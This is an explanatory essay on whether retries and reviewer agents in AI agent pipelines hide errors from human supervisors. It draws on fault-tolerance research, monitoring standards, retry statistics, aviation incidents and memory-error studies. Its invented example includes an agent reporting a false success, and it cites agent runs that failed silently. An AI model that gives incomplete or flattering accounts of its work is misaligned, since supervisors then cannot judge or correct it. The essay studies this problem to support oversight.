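# Does error correction inside AI agent pipelines hide failures from human supervisors?

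## How agent pipelines correct errors and what their supervisors see

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or searching a database, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. An agent pipeline consists of one or more agents and the software that runs them, and it takes a task from a person's instruction to a delivered result. The supervisor is the person responsible for judging that work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Agents make mistakes, and pipelines correct many of them before the supervisor sees anything. Engineers of power plants, aircraft and fault-tolerant computers faced the question this raises long before AI agents existed, namely whether a system that quietly repairs itself gives the people in charge of it a false idea of how reliable it is.

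Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a pipeline to add support for discount codes. The coding agent queries the shop's database to find which tables hold the prices, but the database is overloaded and the query times out. The pipeline has a retry loop, a rule by which it repeats or revises a failed step without asking anyone, so it waits, tries again, and gets an answer on the third attempt. The agent then writes the code, following a note in the project's documentation that gives last year's tax rule. That rule taxed the full price, but the shop now taxes the discounted price. A reviewer agent, an AI agent that checks another agent's work and can send it back for revision, compares the checkout code with the current rule and sends it back with an objection. The coding agent fixes the code, the automated tests pass, and the developer reads a short summary: the shop now supports discount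 codes, and all tests pass.

The part about the tests is true. But the coding agent had also followed the old note when it changed the refund calculation. The reviewer agent missed this, and no test covers it, so the shop now refunds slightly more tax than its customers paid.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure of the delivered service from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. Here the outdated note is a fault, the two wrong tax calculations are errors, and the wrong refund is a failure. The paper notes that many errors never reach the part of the system that a user can perceive. The miscalculation on the checkout page is one of these, a corrected error that the pipeline fixed before delivering its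 result. Fault masking means keeping the output correct despite a fault, so that users do not notice the fault. The note is still in the documentation after the correction. It is now a latent fault, present but unnoticed, and could cause another error in the next task that involves tax.

The refund is a silent failure, a wrong result delivered with no sign that anything is wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.) It would have been a visible failure if there had been a refund test, the test had failed, and the pipeline had delivered the code anyway with the failed test in its report. The agent's statement that the work was done, when it was not, is a false success.

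Coverage is the share of errors that the pipeline corrects before delivery, or the probability that it corrects an error once one has occurred. In the example, the pipeline corrected three of four errors (two timeouts and two wrong calculations), so its coverage was three quarters. The developer saw none of the four and so could not work this out. This matters for trust calibration, the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one whose service people can "justifiably" trust, and they stress the need for justification. Fifty clean summaries give a developer some grounds for trust, but seeing the corrections behind them might have given better grounds, though not necessarily for less trust.

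Some corrections in the example would also have been much more useful to report than others. The developer would have learned almost nothing about the refunds from the timeouts, but the tax correction would have been a reason to check every other place where the code handles tax. Only data from real pipelines can show how many corrections are like the timeouts and how many are like the tax correction.

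### Where evidence of an error could reach a person

Evidence of these failures could appear in the result, the agent's report, the monitoring data or the full trace. The result is the finished code. It contains the correct checkout page, with no sign of the earlier version, and the faulty refund routine, with nothing to flag it. The report is the agent's summary, and such summaries tend to leave out most of what happened. Monitoring data are the counts, durations and error flags that software emits as it runs and that operators watch on dashboards. The trace records each step the agent took and what its tools returned. A complete trace would include both timeouts, the first version of the checkout code and the reviewer agent's objection, among many uneventful steps.

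So correction need not destroy the evidence. It can leave it where the supervisor is least likely to look, and engineers often intend this.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's start, end and status. Spans nest, so the span for a large operation contains the spans for the smaller operations it started. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* recommends leaving errors that the software "retried or handled" off the spans and metrics of an operation that then completes. That operation's status remains unset and its duration metric carries no error label, so an error rate computed from those labels counts the operation as a success. The document's status is still "Development".

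Whether an event is an error depends on the purpose of the call. A "not found" reply is an error if the program needed the item, but not if it was only checking whether the item existed. Agents explore unfamiliar files and databases by making such checks, so a dashboard that flagged every "not found" reply would show mostly false alarms.

The rule still leaves a record of failures at lower levels. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* recommends that each attempt to send a web request get its own span, with its own status and a count of resends. In one of its examples, an incoming request triggers three outgoing ones. The first two fail with a server error, code 500, and the third succeeds with code 200. The error rate is therefore two in three across attempts but zero across completed requests. One of Google Cloud's Java libraries counts operations and attempts separately,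 so a single call adds one to the first count and one or more to the second. However, if a library gives no access to its separate attempts, OpenTelemetry allows one span for the whole operation, and the failed attempts leave no spans.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the rule to agents, recommending that the status of an agent's whole run follow *Recording errors*. (OpenTelemetry has since moved its agent conventions to a separate repository, so the current wording may differ.) In the discount task, the timeouts can leave error flags on their own low-level spans, though not on the agent's run, but knowing about them would not have helped the developer. Knowing about the tax correction would have helped, but it leaves no error flag unless the pipeline's builders add one. An operation counts as failed when it throws an exception or returns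 an error, and the reviewer agent did neither. It ran normally and returned its objection as text. The monitoring data includes messages passed to an agent only if the operator opts in to recording them.

One aim of *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is that "only genuinely unrecoverable failures reach human attention". AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* describes the method. The pipeline first sorts failures by type. It retries a call when a service is briefly unavailable, but not when permission is refused, since the same call would fail every time. Retries follow at growing and partly random intervals, so that many agents do not hit a recovering server at once, and a budget caps their number. The pipeline also rewrites the prompt when a model's output fails validation,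 switches to another tool when a tool call fails, and rebuilds the context when the agent cannot reach its memory. When the retries run out, it falls back on something simpler or passes the case to a human reviewer.

AWS also asks developers to log every recovery action, including the number of retries, the strategy and the outcome, and it describes mature systems as ones that check whether recovered outputs are as good as those from before the failure. It would therefore be unfair to read its guidance as advice to hide failures. But the log's stated purpose is to analyse and tune the recovery, which is work for the people who run the pipeline. The developer who asked for discount codes may never open the log, though they have to decide whether to accept the result.

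### Recovering quietly and failing obviously

Such guidance rests on failure transparency, an old principle of distributed computing, where many machines work on one job. The name can mislead, because a "transparent" failure is one that users do not notice. Veresov, Spenger and colleagues (2024) define the principle precisely in *Failure Transparency in Stateful Dataflow Systems (Technical Report)*, which studies Apache Flink, a system that processes unending streams of events, such as payments or clicks, on many machines. Flink regularly saves a consistent snapshot of the whole computation. When a machine crashes, every process returns to the latest complete snapshot and continues from there.

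Veresov and colleagues distinguish this recovery, which a user may or may not notice, from recovery that a user cannot notice. A system has the second kind if its crash-free part could have produced the same observable output as any run of the whole system, including runs with crashes. They prove that this holds for their model of Flink.

The case for the principle is strong. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs tens of thousands of Flink jobs that handle up to nine billion events per second. Crashes are routine at that scale, and programmers who had to reason about each one would have little attention left for what their programs are meant to do. Where the proof applies, users who never hear of a crash also miss nothing relevant to the output, because a system that never crashed could have produced the same output.

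The proof assumes machines that crash and recover, and channels that deliver messages in order. The timed-out database call fits these assumptions closely enough, but the tax error does not. Unlike a crashed process, which stops, an agent that has misread a rule keeps writing plausible code, and the mistake spreads, in the example from the checkout page to the refunds. When a model then redoes a step after an objection, possibly from a rewritten prompt, the proof doesn't guarantee that the new output is one an error-free run could have produced. Failure transparency in the strict sense therefore covers only some of the errors that agent pipelines correct, and arguably the less interesting ones.

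In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on controlling industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. For example, if a tank's cooling pipe slowly clogs, a controller can hold the temperature steady by opening the valve a little further every hour, which hides the trend from the operator. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature climbs, and the operator learns of a day-old problem only when it is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the automation should also watch for unusual movements of the variables (in this case the valve), and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She thought graceful degradation, a gradual decline in performance instead of a sudden stop, was a virtue in people but a hazard in computers. The number of retries in an agent pipeline is like the valve position, because it can climb from one per task to five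 while every delivered result stays correct.

Bainbridge's case also rests on what operators need in order to take over a process. They need a picture of its current state, which takes time to build; plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over manual control to build one. They also need a working knowledge of how the process behaves, which develops only through use and feedback. Operators who handle frequent alarms get both in their normal work. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She added that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Later experimenters studied this tendency as complacency, which means monitoring automation less than it needs and so missing its failures.

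Specialists in fault tolerance concede much of this. According to Avižienis and colleagues, masking alone will conceal a gradual and possibly fatal loss of the spare capacity it relies on, so practical designs combine it with error detection. They also note that a recurring error indicates a fault that is not transient, and that corrective maintenance deals with faults that have produced errors and been reported. The developer's outdated note had produced an error, but nobody reported it.

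A system can also hide failures and report them at the same time. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes a dilemma between masking every failure and making everything known to the system's controller, and offers the programming language Oz as a partial solution. Oz programmers write the same code whether a component runs on the same machine or a distant one, while each component emits a stream of its fault states that a separate listener can monitor.

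Much of the conflict between the two principles arises because they concern different people. Veresov and colleagues write about end users who have little interest in how the system works inside, while Bainbridge writes about operators who must one day take it over. The supervisor of an agent pipeline can be both, like the developer in the example, who wanted discount codes and did not want to hear about database timeouts, but was also the only person who could ask about the refunds.

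Whether silent correction harms a supervisor depends on three questions, whose answers may conflict. The first is whether evidence is lost. A corrected error may or may not reveal something about the errors that got through, and the same information may be available from another source. The second is whether supervisors would have used the evidence. People who do not open the trace may not read a list of corrections either, and those who read it may draw the wrong conclusion. The third is whether showing corrections would do more harm than good. Bainbridge insisted that failures should be obvious, but she also warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and that artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert would only teach them to distrust the system.

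## What can be inferred when only uncorrected errors are visible

Suppose a pipeline's worker agent makes an error on a share p of its tasks, at most one per task, and the pipeline corrects a share c of those errors before delivery. The supervisor receives wrong results on a share p(1 − c) of tasks. The supervisor can't work out p or c from that rate alone, because a pipeline with frequent errors that corrects most of them can produce the same rate as one with fewer errors that corrects a smaller share.

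Take two invented pipelines. A makes many errors and corrects nearly all of them, while B makes few and corrects a smaller share.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error (p) | 20% | 5% |
| Coverage (c) | 95% | 80% |
| Tasks that fail | 1% | 1% |
| Corrected errors per 100 tasks | 19 | 4 |
| Tasks that fail if coverage drops 20 points | 5% | 2% |

A supervisor who sees only failures can't tell A from B, however long they watch. If they could also count corrected errors, they could tell the two apart within 100 tasks. Identifying A by ten or more corrections would give the wrong answer less than 1% of the time for either pipeline. The difference matters once correction weakens, perhaps because someone has switched the reviewer agent to a cheaper model. A relied on correction far more than B did, so the same 20-point drop in coverage adds many more failures to A than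 to B.

Counting only corrections also has weaknesses. When A's coverage drops from 95% to 75%, its corrections fall from 19 to 15 per 100 tasks, which could easily be chance and, if anything, looks like an improvement. The count is more useful for detecting a worker that is getting worse. If A's worker starts to err on 40% of tasks, corrections rise from 19 to 38, while failures rise only from one to two. But the number of corrections doesn't determine the number of failures. Nineteen corrections per 100 tasks are consistent with A, but also with a pipeline that errs on 38% of tasks, corrects half of its errors and fails on 19%. A supervisor who has both counts can calculate the error rate p, which is their sum, and the coverage c, which is the corrected share of that sum. This is harder with real logs, because reviewer agents also object to correct work, and each such objection looks like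 a corrected error.

So far we have assumed that the supervisor eventually notices every failure. If they notice only a share d, they see failures at the rate p(1 − c)d, and a clean record may mean either that the pipeline rarely fails or that its failures go unnoticed. If every failure is silent, the record is clean whatever p and c are. Corrected errors are then the only sign that the worker errs at all, and the supervisor has to check a sample of delivered results to learn the failure rate. Silent failures are a realistic concern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks such as refunds and booking changes, and many of the failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions. Late discovery is a milder form of the same problem. The online shop may not find its refund error until it files its taxes, whereas the correction to the checkout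 page was on record the same day.

### How much a clean record establishes

When failures are rare, people have to observe many tasks to judge how often they happen, even if they notice each failure at once. A pipeline that fails on 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure (0.99^100), and one that fails on 2% has a 13% chance.

If a supervisor sees no failures in n tasks, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After 300 clean tasks, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below about 0.1%.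 The developer with fifty clean summaries could rule out only rates above about 6%. The rule assumes that the tasks are independent of each other and similar to future tasks.

Over 300 tasks, A would correct about 57 errors and B about 12. Corrections accumulate faster than failures in any pipeline with coverage above one half, which is the main statistical reason to want data on corrections.

### Why retries may remove fewer errors than they seem to

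Suppose an agent fails on 30% of attempts, and the pipeline detects every failure and allows up to three attempts per task. If attempts are independent, all three fail on 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of tasks. Now suppose the agent always fails on a tenth of the tasks and fails 22% of the time on the rest. The first attempt still fails on about 30% of tasks, but about 11% remain unsolved after three attempts, roughly four times as many as in the first case. Further attempts would barely reduce that share.

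This happens because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one of the impossible ones. That chance starts at 10%, rises to 33% after one failure and reaches 69% after two. The chance that the next attempt succeeds therefore falls from 70% to 52% and then to 24%. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule in *RetryRoute*. Let q be the agent's chance of success on a given task, which can vary between tasks. After a failure, the average chance of success on the next attempt falls by Var(q)/E(1 − q), the variance of q divided by the average chance of failure, both calculated over the tasks that were unsolved before that failure. In the example, the drop after the first failure is 0.054/0.30, or 18 percentage points. If q is the same for every task, the variance is zero and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt.

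Engineers of fault-tolerant machines make the same distinction based on the cause of the error. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) explains that a retry usually masks an error from a transient fault, such as a voltage surge, while a persistent fault keeps producing errors however often the system retries. The database overload in the discount task was a transient fault, but the outdated tax note was a persistent one, and an agent that reread it would probably have made the same mistake.

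Measurements on AI models look much more like the second calculation than the first:

- Cui and colleagues had six image-editing models retry edits that automatic judges had rejected. A retry succeeded only 17–53% as often as a first try.
- Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.
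- Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests, with eight attempts at each chain. GPT-6 Astra completed 53% of chains on an average attempt and 64% at least once in eight, where independence would predict over 99%.

Successes also tend to repeat on the same task. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, so it was reliable on much of what it could do. If its successes had been independent, it would have solved about 0.03% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

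Retries might even make things worse if the failed attempt stays in the text that the model reads. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this effect and applies the model to figures from Verdent, a vendor of coding agents, whose agent solved 76.1% of problems in one attempt and 81.2% in three. If the attempts were independent, three would be expected to solve 98.6%. Yang's model matches the 81.2% almost exactly, but Yang used that number to calculate the model's one unknown, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Variation in problem difficulty would explain the gap equally well. Yang accepts that explanation for another agent, which solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if the attempts were independent.

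The calculations above assume a perfect check on each attempt. When the check is imperfect, the number of retries also indicates how likely the final result is to be right. If the check in the example accepts every correct attempt and a tenth of the wrong ones, a result that passes on the first attempt is right 96% of the time, one that passes on the second 92%, and one that passes on the third 76%. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern. A second automatic judge agreed with 84–93% of the edits that had passed on the first try, but with only 51–75% of those that had passed after a failure. The delivered images don't show whether earlier attempts failed, so a supervisor would need the retry count to know which ones to inspect.

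### Whether the surviving errors are the hardest to spot

A reviewer agent removes the errors it recognises, so only the errors it missed reach the supervisor. If people and models have trouble spotting the same errors, the remaining ones will be few but unusually hard for the supervisor to spot.

Suppose half of a worker's errors are easy to catch and half are hard. The reviewer agent catches 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and the supervisor would catch 90% and 30%. Without the reviewer, the supervisor would find 60% of all the errors. Of those that survive review, the supervisor would find only about 35%, because nearly all of them are hard. A supervisor who judged their own skill by unreviewed work would therefore overestimate the share of surviving errors they catch.

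The idea comes from work on software safety. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* credits Eckhardt and Lee with proposing in 1985 that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others for any program. When one program fails on an input, the input was probably a hard one, so a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too. The evidence that this extends from programs to people is mixed.

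Models share blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated that ten AI judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The errors that survive review are also not a random sample. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Seven errors escaped every reviewer, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake.

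Some results suggest that people would struggle with the same cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Since the AI was wrong on about 31% of items, people were right on fewer than three in ten of those it got wrong. That supports the argument only if people did better on the items the AI got right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, strongly in one dataset and modestly in another.

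Other studies suggest the opposite. In *Can You Trust What You See? (2026)*, people and models tried to detect synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Each model's accuracy on individual images correlated strongly with other models' (0.66–0.84) but only weakly with people's (0.26–0.34). In *Humanity's First Exam (2026)*, people did best on images and worst on logic and mathematics, while the models did the reverse. Even omissions may be no harder for people to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence (2026)* cites a study in which physicians caught omissions in AI-drafted messages about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

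People may also have information that models lack. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch (2026)* studied reviews of instruction files for coding agents. In 109 of 139 cases where people and an AI had reviewed the same AI-written file, the people raised a concern the AI had missed, often about whether a rule was out of date or should exist at all. These counts don't show what share of the AI's misses the people caught. But the refund error also came from an outdated rule, and the shop's developer might have known about the tax change without reading any code.

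This evidence suggests that the surviving errors are hard for other models to catch and, on average, probably somewhat harder than usual for people. It does not show that they are generally the errors people find hardest. Adding a human check to an AI review seems to help more than adding another AI review, at least where the person knows something about the task that the models do not. It is less certain whether supervisors use that advantage. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, saw considerable room for people and AI to make up for each other's mistakes, but people who had AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often.

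### Judging a redundant system from outside or inside

Safety engineers faced a simpler version of the supervisor's problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) consider a system that shuts down a dangerous plant. Its two channels are built differently (one might read pressure and the other temperature), and either can trigger the shutdown alone, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand for a shutdown. An assessor can treat the system as a "black box" and record only whether the plant shut down, or as a "clear box" and also record each time one channel failed but the other masked the failure.

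Littlewood and colleagues use Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it on the test results. In one worked example, the assessor knows that the pressure channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the temperature channel once in 2,000, but not how often the failures coincide. The prior treats every possible rate of coincident failures as equally likely, so on average half of the temperature channel's failures coincide with a pressure failure. In a test of 10,000 demands, the pressure channel fails ten times and the temperature channel five times.

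If none of these failures coincide, the system never fails. An assessor who sees only whether the system fails then has a median estimate of 0.7 failures per 10,000 demands. An assessor who also sees each channel's failures estimates 0.5, because the pressure channel worked all five times the temperature channel failed. If all five failures coincide, the estimates are 3.75 without the channel data and 4.4 with it, because the pressure channel failed every time the temperature channel did. Without the channel data, the assessor is therefore too pessimistic in the first case and too optimistic in the second.

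Masked failures can therefore justify either more or less trust, depending on how they compare with the failures that got through. The differences in this example are small, as Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge, and the method is hard to apply because its results depend on priors that even experts struggle to specify. Agent pipelines add another difficulty because a log of reviewer objections doesn't show which objections were about real errors, whereas each channel in the shutdown system either requests a shutdown or does not.

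The shutdown example also keeps every failure rate fixed, whereas *Why Must Systems Be Operated?*, by the AWS engineer Brooker, considers rates that change. In Brooker's example, a load balancer spreads requests over several web servers and stops using any that fail its health checks. The servers fail one by one, and users notice nothing until the last one fails or the remaining ones collapse under the load. Monitoring from outside shows only whether the system has visibly failed, not how close it is to failing. Saltzer and Kaashoek say that fault-tolerant systems usually fail this way, because failures "grew unnoticed" until they exceeded what the design could tolerate. They recommend that each module report the errors it masks and that someone read the reports, but they admit that it is hard to motivate people to check something that seems to work.

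The comparison with agents is imperfect because a dead server reduces the system's spare capacity, whereas a reviewer agent that has caught one error is no less able to catch the next. A pipeline instead drifts when its worker or its tasks change. In pipeline A, the worker's error rate could double and add only one failure per 100 tasks, which a supervisor would probably put down to chance. The reviewer agent would then have twice as many errors to catch, and any later decline in its catch rate would let through twice as many extra errors as the same decline would have before.

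### When the outside view is enough

The strongest objection to this argument is that many supervisors need to know only how often the whole pipeline fails. They can measure that by counting failures, without knowing p or c. If conditions are stable and there are many tasks, the observed failure rate approaches the true rate, and records of corrected errors only give supervisors more to read. Pipelines A and B, for example, both fail on 1% of tasks, so a supervisor who chose B because it makes fewer corrections would gain nothing as long as neither pipeline changed.

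Littlewood and colleagues show that if the assessor's prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a common choice, estimates based on system failures alone are identical to estimates that also use the behaviour of the individual channels, whatever that behaviour was. For a pipeline whose tasks end as clean, corrected or failed, such a prior assumes that the share of failures is independent of how the remaining tasks divide between clean and corrected. A supervisor who holds it would therefore learn nothing about failures from corrections. But Littlewood and colleagues warn against adopting the prior merely because it makes the calculation easy, since it rules out in advance learning anything from the masked failures.

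The reply fits a pipeline that sorts thousands of customer messages a day, where a wrong result does little harm and customers complain about it within hours. It fits much less well where a single failure does serious harm, because a supervisor can't wait for enough failures to estimate a rate. It fails where failures are silent, because the supervisor then has no count. As the edits that passed only after a retry show, it also does not help a supervisor decide which of today's results to inspect. And it stops holding when the model, the tools or the tasks change, which in agent pipelines can happen without the supervisor's knowledge. Even for ordinary hardware, Saltzer and Kaashoek call it a "risky assumption" that past samples predict the future.

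The reply also depends on corrected errors and failures having separate causes. The timeouts and the wrong refund in the discount task did, but the two tax errors shared a cause. How often corrected errors and failures share a cause is an empirical question that no prior can settle, and the longest relevant records come from aircraft and computers.

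## Aircraft and computers that kept working with hidden faults

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur suddenly pitched up and lost more than 100 knots of airspeed. One of the causes was a sensor that had failed four years earlier. The aircraft's software had worked around the failure so well that no pilot had needed to know about it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), gives the date of each hidden fault and any sign it left.

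### The Boeing 777 near Perth

The sensor belonged to the air data inertial reference unit, which supplies speed, altitude and acceleration to the autopilot and the flight computers. The unit contains more parts of each kind than it needs, including six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors. When one fails, the unit's software stops using it and the unit keeps working. This spares crews from dealing with such failures, and it lets airlines postpone repairs. Four parts of this unit failed:

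| Date | Part that failed | Sign it left |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2001 | Accelerometer 5 | A maintenance message |
| 16 November 2004 | Processor 2 | Nothing new |
| 30 May 2005 | Gyroscope 1 | Nothing new |
| 1 August 2005 | Accelerometer 6 | A status message in the cockpit, as the upset began |

The first failure in a group of parts produced only a maintenance message, which engineers could read at a terminal while the aircraft was on the ground. A second failure in the same group produced a status message in the cockpit, and the airline then had three days to replace the unit. The processor and the gyroscope were each the first of their group to fail, and the message from 2001 already covered them. Boeing told the investigators that when a unit had only a maintenance message, airlines decided whether to replace it "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

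That would have been reasonable if the unit had worked as its designers intended, but its software had a flaw. The unit restarted each time the aircraft's electrical system came back on, and after a restart the software that calculated accelerations for the flight controls no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as faulty. The maintenance computer still held the record of the failure, but the start-up sequence did not check it. This made no difference until accelerometer 6 failed during the climb. The software correctly stopped using accelerometer 6, but it started using accelerometer 5 again. Most failed accelerometers put out a zero, but this one put out high values, and the unit passed the resulting accelerations on as valid.

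The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots' displays warned that it was flying both too fast and too slowly. Boeing gave crews of its other aircraft types a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but 777 crews had none, because the unit's built-in spare parts were supposed to make the problem impossible. The pilots did not know which instruments to believe. Each time they switched the autopilot back on, the aircraft pitched or banked again, so they flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

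A backup unit with its own accelerometers also limited the harm. The primary flight computer compared the two units' values and used a middle value, which reduced the effect of the false readings. Boeing's early tests had indicated that such readings could not occur and that the comparison was unnecessary, but Boeing kept it. According to the ATSB, the comparison prevented a more severe upset.

Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, say they do not want to undermine redundancy. They accept that masking reduces a crew's workload and lets maintenance teams concentrate on urgent repairs, but they worry that both groups may fail to notice the spare capacity running down. They add that designers who assume a fault will never reach the crew also leave out the training and documents the crew would need if it did.

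The case is weaker evidence for making corrections visible than it first appears. The airline's engineers had access to the maintenance message, but no rule required them to act on it. The ATSB's main findings list the software flaw, not the postponed repair, as the only contributing factor. The unit's manufacturer also found records of four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, with no reports of false values from any of them, so even a second failure was usually harmless.

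The message was also too vague, because it indicated an internal failure without distinguishing an accelerometer stuck at a high value from a dead gyroscope. After the incident, the airline told its crews to check for failed accelerometers before departure. If they found one, they had to make sure that the backup unit worked and keep the autopilot off below 500 feet. Crews could use the information about the masked fault once they knew which part had failed and which remaining defence they depended on.

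The software flaw had itself been masked, because other functions in version 03 happened to suppress its effect. Nobody had discovered the flaw when version 04 changed those functions in December 1998 to make workshop repairs easier, which allowed the flaw to take effect. After the incident, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to install version 03 as an emergency remedy, which masked the flaw again. The manufacturer removed the flaw in version 08.

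### Autopilots that compensated until they reached their limit

The 777's fault lay dormant until a second one exposed it, but an autopilot can also hide a growing problem, as Bainbridge's temperature controller hid the clogged pipe. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The uneven thrust would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could no longer do so. By then, in Norman's account, the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged.

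Another crew had better luck. In a 1987 report to NASA's voluntary safety database, a captain described how the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds, caused by fuel pouring out of one wing. The second officer noticed fuel falling in a tank that was not supplying the engines. The captain then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right, although the aircraft was flying level. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

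Norman points out that the crew had the information they needed. The autopilot moves the same wheel the pilots use, so any of the three could have seen it turning. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a simulator, and the second officer again failed to notice the wheel turning, despite having read the original report. One run proves little, but it suggests that people can overlook a visible sign even when they know about it.

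Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have looked for the cause. Norman objects to automatic correction only when it happens without comment. He thinks designers leave the comment out because the device does not need it. An autopilot that holds the aircraft level has met its specification, whether or not anyone knows how much it is correcting.

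One of Norman's cases involves no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but the captain hardly ever answered, so his silence did not seem strange. Likewise, if an agent pipeline's reports never mention difficulties, a report that mentions none gives the supervisor no reason to think the task went smoothly.

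Norman did not think the remedy was easy, partly because he thought crews already had too many alarms. A programmer could make an autopilot warn about a turning wheel, but the next problem would involve a different system, and noticing it would require a machine that understood the aircraft. Language models have removed part of this obstacle because an agent can describe a problem that nobody programmed it to look for, though it may not do so reliably.

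### Corrected and uncorrectable errors in computer memory

Investigators study aircraft incidents because something went wrong, so these cases can't show how often a masked fault leads to a failure. Measuring that requires a record of all masked errors, including the harmless ones, which computer memory provides. Servers store extra bits with their data, typically enough for the hardware to correct one wrong bit in a word of data and to detect two without correcting them. The hardware counts the errors it corrects while programs run normally. An uncorrectable error usually crashes the machine, so it corresponds to a visible failure in a pipeline.

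In *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009) analysed these counts for most of Google's servers over two and a half years. About a third of the machines had at least one corrected error per year, and 1.3% had an uncorrectable one. A memory module (an individually replaceable circuit board) was 27 to more than 400 times more likely to have an uncorrectable error in a month with corrected errors than in a month without, depending on the type of machine. Between 65% and 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected error in the same month.

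Corrected errors were therefore highly informative, but they were a poor warning of imminent failure. Even after a corrected error, a module's chance of an uncorrectable one was only 0.1–2.3% per month. An operator who replaced every module that had a corrected error would replace about 43 for each one that was about to fail at the top of that range, and about 1,000 at the bottom. Schroeder and colleagues tried more elaborate predictions and did not do much better. They thought early replacement might be worthwhile only where downtime was very expensive.

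The link probably exists because the same physical defects cause both kinds of error. A fifth of the affected modules produced over 94% of the corrected errors, and a module that had one corrected error usually had another within the month. Errors caused mostly by cosmic rays would have been scattered at random. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that many errors came from permanent damage, such as a bit stuck at one value.

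In Google's data, as in the invented pipelines A and B, the number of corrections did not determine the number of failures. Different types of machine had similar rates of corrected errors, but some had several times as many uncorrectable ones, probably because they used weaker correcting codes. Corrected errors helped to identify the bad modules within one type of machine but were a poor guide to which type was more reliable.

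*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that uncorrectable errors affected only 0.03% of Facebook's servers per month and were about 69 times rarer than corrected ones. Waiting for failures would therefore have been a slow way to learn about faults.

Later studies looked at the kind of corrected error as well as the number. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Error Bits for Memory Failure Prediction*, used logs from about 200,000 servers to train models that predict uncorrectable errors. A model that used the number of corrected errors, the location of faults and facts such as the server's age predicted 51% of the failures in the test data, and 30% of its alarms were right. When it also used the pattern of wrong bits within each error, it predicted 82%, and 53% of its alarms were right. Adjacent wrong bits, for instance, were a worse sign than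 the same number spread out.

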